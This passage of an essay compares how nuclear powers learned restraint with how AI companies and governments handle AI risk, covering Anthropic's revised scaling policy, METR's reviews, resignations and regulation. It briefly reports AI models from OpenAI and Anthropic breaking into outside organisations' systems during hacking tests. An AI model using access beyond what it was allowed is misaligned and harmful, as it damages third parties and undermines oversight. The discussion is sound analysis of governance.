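| Agreement on a direct line between Washington and Moscow | June 1963 | 8 months |
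| Treaty banning nuclear tests except underground | August 1963 | 10 months |
| Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opens for signature | July 1968 | nearly 6 years |
| First limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them | May 1972 | more than 9 years |
| First treaty requiring large cuts in long-range weapons (START I) | July 1991 | nearly 29 years |

The quick measures did not require either side to give up any weapons. While diplomats worked on the other measures, the world's stockpile grew from about 30,000 warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000. Most of that reduction came after the Cold War ended, when the two sides had less reason to fear each other, so better relations may explain it just as well as better judgement.

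The locks on American weapons are a better example of foresight. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found aircraft carrying American bombs with very little to stop someone from stealing or using one. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. Other parts of the armed forces took much longer to accept such controls, and missile submarines had no comparable system until the late 1990s.

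### Nuclear accidents that almost happened

Organisations learned less from the Cuban missile crisis than leaders did. Scott Sagan describes dangerous incidents from October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then fired the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody had considered how the Soviet Union might interpret the launch. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without permission, and somebody altered the evidence before investigators could report it.

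On 28 October, the North American air defence command was told that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned the report was false only when nothing exploded. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. None of the three incidents led the military to change the procedures involved. The Air Force built a separate site for testing only after the same command's computers again mistook a simulated Soviet attack for a real one in November 1979.

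The most instructive case began as an attempt to improve safety. Around 1960 the United States built a large radar station at Thule in Greenland to give warning of Soviet missiles. Planners worried that if the station went silent, they would not know whether a cable had broken or a Soviet bomb had hit it. They first installed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling above, whose crew could report whether the base was still there. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to a force that was always ready for war.

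On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on the bomber because a crew member had put foam cushions near a heating vent. The crew bailed out, and one man died. The plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been, commanders might have lost contact with the radar, the base and the bomber all at once, while sensors correctly detected a nuclear blast. It would have looked like a Soviet attack. The bomber was meant as an extra safeguard, but it had created a new way for the system to fail, which Scott Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters had imagined.

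Waltz's supporters can point out that the bombs' safety design worked, that nobody launched a weapon in response to the Tampa false alarm, and that officers are less likely to believe a false alarm when there is no crisis. Governments also stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the crash. But the Strategic Air Command still planned to fly nuclear-armed bombers over Thule in future crises, when a false alarm would have been most dangerous.

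### Whether the public would object

Part of the restraint might come from moral revulsion. In a Gallup poll of August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. In 2015, only 56% told the Pew Research Center that it had been justified. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suspected that attitudes had changed less than these polls suggested, because people judging a war from 70 years ago had nothing at stake.

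A survey experiment published in 2017 described an imaginary war in which Iran had attacked an American ship and an American invasion had stalled. The president could continue the ground war, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to make Iran surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred to use the bomb when it was expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it was expected to kill two million. In both versions, close to 60% said they would approve if the president chose the bomb.

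Valentino says in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that their findings over the decade were "generally rather disheartening". The two researchers have since looked for information and arguments that might change people's minds. Survey respondents were not making a real decision, and the scenario left them with two bad choices. Generals, allies and advisers might also restrain a president more than voters would. But a president would apparently be wrong to believe that the public would never forgive a nuclear strike.

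### Arms control in 2026

Governments can also lose what they have learned. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and the war in Ukraine kept them from returning to normal.

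New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any agreed limit for the first time in decades. Together they own about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

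Donald Trump wants China to join any new agreement, but China considers its arsenal too small for that. Russia wants it to cover British and French weapons. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân* (2026) reports that Russia says it offered to keep to the old warhead limits for another year and got no answer. It also reports that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. These governments have let the treaties lapse because each has conditions that the others will not accept, not because they have forgotten how destructive the weapons are.

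### What survival can prove

The 77 years without nuclear war since a second country got the bomb in 1949 are the strongest argument that nuclear states behave responsibly, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting this far without one would still have been 46%, compared with 93% if the risk had been 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

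The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war would have killed everybody, anyone looking back would find that none had happened, however reckless governments had been. A real war would probably have left many survivors, so the absence of one is still some evidence of safety. People would certainly have survived to record a smaller disaster, such as an accidental explosion that destroyed one city or an exchange of a few bombs between India and Pakistan. Neither has happened, and that is real evidence of some safety.

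Luck and judgement are hard to separate even in a single case. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. His good judgement may have prevented a disaster, but it was luck that he was working that night. He later said that he had been only about half sure, and that colleagues with a more conventional military training might have reported an attack.

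Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Scott Sagan unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. Sagan compared the superpowers' experience to walking across thin ice, and thought that having done it once was no reason to expect to do it safely again.

### Has violence declined as power has grown?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader case for optimism in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the same centuries in which weapons became most destructive. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the late Middle Ages, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Pinker attributes the decline to stronger states, trade, wider sympathies and better reasoning. If he is right, people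 have become wiser in at least one important respect as their power has grown.

The evidence on murder is strong because there are so many cases, but the evidence on large wars is weaker because they are rare. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied two thousand years of war and found that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. We can therefore learn little from an average over a quiet period, which leaves those wars out. They estimate that wars that kill tens of millions come more than a century apart on average, so we should expect several decades without one even if nothing has changed. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

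Small wars are common enough to give a clearer answer, but researchers disagree about how to count them. In *Wars are becoming less frequent*, Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) disputed two economic historians' finding that wars were becoming more frequent. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller adjusted for how many opportunities countries had to fight. He found that they used force less after the Cold War, but he saw no steady decline over two centuries and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

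These critics have not proved Pinker wrong about war, because the data are too sparse either to confirm a decline or to rule one out. The dispute also has limited bearing on the wisdom gap. People could become more peaceful and still be in more danger if wars became half as common but the worst possible war became a hundred times as deadly.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who write about AI often use nuclear weapons as a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states could deter each other from racing for control of advanced AI by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far, an idea modelled on nuclear deterrence. The weakness is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas governments may disagree about whether a rival's AI project has gone too far, or not know that it exists. Waltz thought leaders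 were cautious with nuclear weapons because anyone could picture the result of a mistake, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and most uses of AI are profitable and harmless.

Scott Sagan's side of the debate applies better to AI. AI companies are also complex organisations that work fast, keep secrets and have goals besides safety. They too add safeguards to systems they do not fully understand, and their staff may have reasons not to report a fault.

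Eight decades after the first nuclear weapons were built, only nine countries have them, while many companies can already build capable AI models. Governments funded and controlled nuclear weapons and had nothing to sell. The most advanced AI is built by private companies that need paying customers and can lose them if they delay releases. A treaty between two governments could cover most of the world's warheads, but an agreement on AI would have to bind companies too.

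AI also leaves less time to learn than nuclear weapons did, because companies release more capable models every few months. Cohen's three leaders became frightened of their nuclear weapons between three and twelve years after they had usable ones, and the first treaty requiring large cuts in long-range arsenals took nearly three decades.

Speed also matters within a crisis. Kennedy had thirteen days to deal with the missiles in Cuba. In an interview for the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Horowitz discussed the risk of "machine-speed" conflict, especially for states unsure their weapons would survive a first strike. He also said that developers have to train AI for nuclear systems on simulations, because nobody has data from a nuclear war, and that people tend to trust automated advice too much. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use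 nuclear weapons. But human control helps only if the person in charge is willing to question the system's output, as Petrov did.

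## Have AI companies and governments become more responsible as AI has advanced?

AI companies have had far less practice with dangerous technology than nuclear-armed states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first policies on catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024, when few governments had laws covering the most capable AI models. Since then, several companies have weakened their promises, though at least one, Anthropic, now discloses more about the risks. Governments have passed some laws and dropped or delayed others.

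### Capability and grades since 2023

METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about five minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the best figure from late 2025 as 4 hours 49 minutes. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more.

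The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that METR can hardly measure models this capable because only five of its 228 test tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Progress has also been fast on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

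Responsibility is harder to measure. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Reviewers grade companies from A+ to F. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic ranked first of six companies with a C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Year | Longest METR time horizon | Highest grade in the AI Safety Index |
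|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 5 minutes | no index yet |
| 2024 | about 40 minutes | C |
| 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | C+ |
| 2026 | at least 16 hours (March) | C+ (July) |

The time horizon grew nearly 200-fold while the best grade rose by a third of a letter. The two columns have no common unit, so we can't subtract one from the other to measure the wisdom gap. But if companies were becoming more responsible as their models became more capable, we would expect most grades to rise, and in 2026 most did not. The next table compares the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with those in the previous edition.

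| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | "Existential safety" only, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that Mistral, the leading European company, came last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws.

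The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so the grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, and a careful but secretive company would do badly. Reviewers may reasonably expect more from a company whose models have become more dangerous, so a steady C+ could hide some improvement.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all four and twelve other companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set in advance.

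### One company's promise, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has the highest grade and keeps the most detailed record of its changes. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, which consisted of if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of danger.

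As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The table shows the main changes up to July 2026.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of every three; some fixed testing methods |
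| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for AI that could help state weapons programmes | The promise to prepare tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | The requirement that ASL-3 security protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, published safety goals, outside review in some cases | The promise to hold back unsafe models whatever rivals do |
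| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | More power for a supervising trust; a duty to disclose that it has redacted a risk report | Access to completely unredacted reports for all staff with ordinary clearance |

Some of the loosening followed lapses. On a page recording the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests, so these may have missed some of what the models could do. It then doubled the interval between tests because, it said, the short deadline led to rushed work. Only Anthropic assessed the risk from these lapses, which it judged to be minimal, but it disclosed them without being legally required to.

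In 2023 Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the company had not published the detailed warning tests that the original promise included.

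Eight days before that release, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a commitment is weak if the company can rewrite it just before it applies.

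### Why Anthropic gave up its main promise

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the new structure, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic argues, much as the race models do, that the total danger depends on every developer. If one stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage.

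In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also reviews what the old policy achieved. The company built better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons because the policy required it to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

Anthropic had also hoped that the thresholds would work like alarms and persuade governments and rivals to act together, but nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests no longer showed much about whether a model was dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.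 Some planned safeguards might be impossible for a single company, since a RAND report had concluded that nobody could yet reliably protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must at least match their precautions. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. These promises would therefore seldom bind it in a close race, when companies appear to take the most risk, judging by the models. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

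In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that it broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and that it depends on trust in Anthropic. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, and it welcomes the risk reports, though these still depend mostly on what Anthropic chooses to report. It also fears that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

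Both assessments seem right. Anthropic became more candid about what it could promise, and candour about one's limits is part of wisdom. But it also made itself less accountable, because it can change a stated plan without breaking a promise.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk assessments, so we can compare some of the company's public documents with evidence from inside it. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

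The next report came out in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of its 186 pages on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The policy required such filters throughout that time, but only the disclosure revealed that they had been incomplete.

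The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A company whose models help to build better models could make progress faster than anyone can check whether the new models are safe. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this speedup, which applies if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and AI is probably the cause.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of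 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

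METR's own investigation took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Its researchers studied internal test scores, records of computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
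- Scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- More computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and most of it in October 2026 probably came from using AI for research.
- METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of this had changed several times and it was not confident.

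Outsiders cannot check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed a smaller review published two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing.

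Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That danger is real, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust a company, and reviewers it admitted, about the risk that matters most to both of them. METR takes no payment for its work, but it needs access that the companies can refuse.

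Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

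Anthropic deserves credit for making the announcement when it could have waited until it was certain. But meeting the threshold now leads mainly to more security work, monitoring, reports and outside review. The 2025 promise would have required a company without adequate safeguards for such a model to hold it back, whereas version 3.4 requires this only in the two situations that depend on the company's competitors.

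Anthropic has also done some of what it planned. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways round the company's safeguards, nearly three months before the target date. Anthropic wanted the system to match all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, and it again assessed the result itself.

### Resignations and the call to "pace the frontier"

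Two disclosures in July 2026, both described in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), showed how far practice could depart from policy. OpenAI said that two of its models had broken into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Days later, Anthropic said that versions of Claude had broken into three organisations during similar tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access. Both companies were running the tests to measure danger, so a safeguard had become a new source of accidents, as Scott Sagan found had happened at Thule.

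In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, adds that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but left because he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI superior to humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

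Mrinank Sharma wrote about people failing to act on their values, but Coxon thought that sincere people would still compromise on safety because they were competing.

Anthropic made no immediate comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, answered publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said Anthropic did not have a plan yet. Few industries have senior safety staff who would say this about their own employer. His answer suggests that ignorance of the danger is not the main problem at Anthropic.

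By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026) that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Two resignations cannot show how most staff feel, and people who leave in protest are likely to be the most critical, but both men had worked closely on what they criticised.

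On 12 September, a few days after Coxon left, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. In January he had thought only a slight slowdown was possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it.

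In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share-offering filing that Anthropic would carry out only one part of its "pacing the frontier" proposal alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and would slow down only if the whole industry did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in the filing that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

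METR was measuring a doubled rate of progress in the same weeks. Amodei had asked for a joint slowdown and nobody had agreed to one, so this doesn't make him a hypocrite. But so far the companies have only supported the idea, which requires no sacrifice until somebody has to delay a model.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

People also disagree about who should be responsible for AI, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work.

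The courts have also disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic had asked all the court's judges to reconsider.

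Anthropic and the government can each appeal to one part of what responsibility means. Anthropic was treating its product's effects on other people as its own concern, as Jonas thought powerful people should. It also knows better than any general how often Claude makes mistakes. But the government answers to voters and courts in a way that a company does not. Mowshowitz reads the share offering as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule even the trust that is supposed to supervise the company. If a private firm could decide which lawful military operations to allow, a less scrupulous firm could use the same power for worse ends.

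The government's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Voters can punish a president for a badly run war, but a government that watches its citizens closely may find it easier to escape punishment for anything. The dispute also affects companies that took no part in it, because they have seen that a company can suffer for insisting on limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already listed the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had moved away from earlier bans.

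### Why law arrives late

Governments tend to fall behind new technology, and the American sociologist William Ogburn offered an explanation in *Social Change* (1922). He divided culture into material things, such as machines, and the laws, customs and beliefs by which people adapt to them. The material things usually change first, and he called the delay before the rest adapts cultural lag. His best example was industrial accidents. By about 1870 many American factory workers were being injured, but courts still applied rules from the days of small workshops, under which an injured worker often got nothing. Most states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910.

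Ogburn's idea is close to the descriptive part of the wisdom gap, but he thought people needed to adjust particular institutions, not improve their characters. His account is weak because somebody has to decide what the right adjustment would have been, and people often agree on this only afterwards.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why starting earlier does not solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has grown around it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody then could have planned for traffic jams and exhaust fumes, and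 by the time people could, whole cities depended on cars.

This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that are easy to correct. That helps with most inventions but offers little protection against an irreversible first mistake, which is what Tegmark and Ord fear.

### How long one law took

The European Union's AI Act is a good test because the European Commission proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

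| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Parliament and member states agree on the content | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on a few uses take effect | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Makers of general-purpose models acquire legal duties | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
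| The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act illustrates the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used. The proposal classified AI systems by their use, such as choosing job applicants or grading exams, and included no specific rules for models that can do thousands of different things. Legislators had to add those rules after such models had become common.

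The second half of the dilemma appeared in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk uses, to as late as December 2027 for most of them. Companies had complained about the burden, and European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Legislators left two of the five years between the Act's entry into force and the first possible fines for makers of general-purpose models, to give companies time to comply. Negotiations between 27 countries also let more people object to bad rules, so a faster law might have been worse. Still, METR's time horizon grew from about five minutes to at least 16 hours in the three years after March 2023, while the law was still becoming enforceable.

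The Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The first serious test of these powers may come from the July break-ins. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover the kind of testing involved, which would mean that a law produced over five years does not apply to one of the clearest warnings so far.

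In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks. The federal government has mostly encouraged companies to regulate themselves.

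### Talks between governments

International efforts began well. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. But at a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

Talks between the United States and China resumed in 2026, after the break-ins. In September, about two months after the July disclosures, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, following a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their direct line,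 so governments can sometimes react quickly to a scare.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that neither government put this in a written statement. An unwritten agreement can still influence officials, but nobody can inspect it, and each side may remember it differently.

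Britain has proposed a more formal agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants members of the G20 group of large economies, which Britain leads in 2027, to adopt the compact.

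The proposal goes further than the Bletchley declaration by asking for independent checks, which METR's experience suggests are worth having. But it is only a proposal, and Britain has no general AI law, though a parliamentary committee called for one in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham thinks international principles should come first. He has the same reason as Anthropic for not acting alone, which is that strict rules in one place may move the work elsewhere. But if every government and company waits for the others, they can all support restraint in principle without having to practise it.

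### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have more time than all this implies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve very fast while adoption takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around electric motors and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years.

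On this view, AI affects the world only as fast as hospitals, banks and armies change how they work, and they change slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators can then learn from small failures, as they did with cars and aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging AI's spread by its number of users. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The two recommend making society more resilient, and they oppose drastic measures based on guesses about superintelligence.

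The figures for 2026 partly support them. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centres, an obvious target for chatbots, employed only 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America. Regulators can act quickly when a failure is visible and they know whose permission to withdraw. California barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways after some entered a closed construction area on one, although nobody had been hurt.

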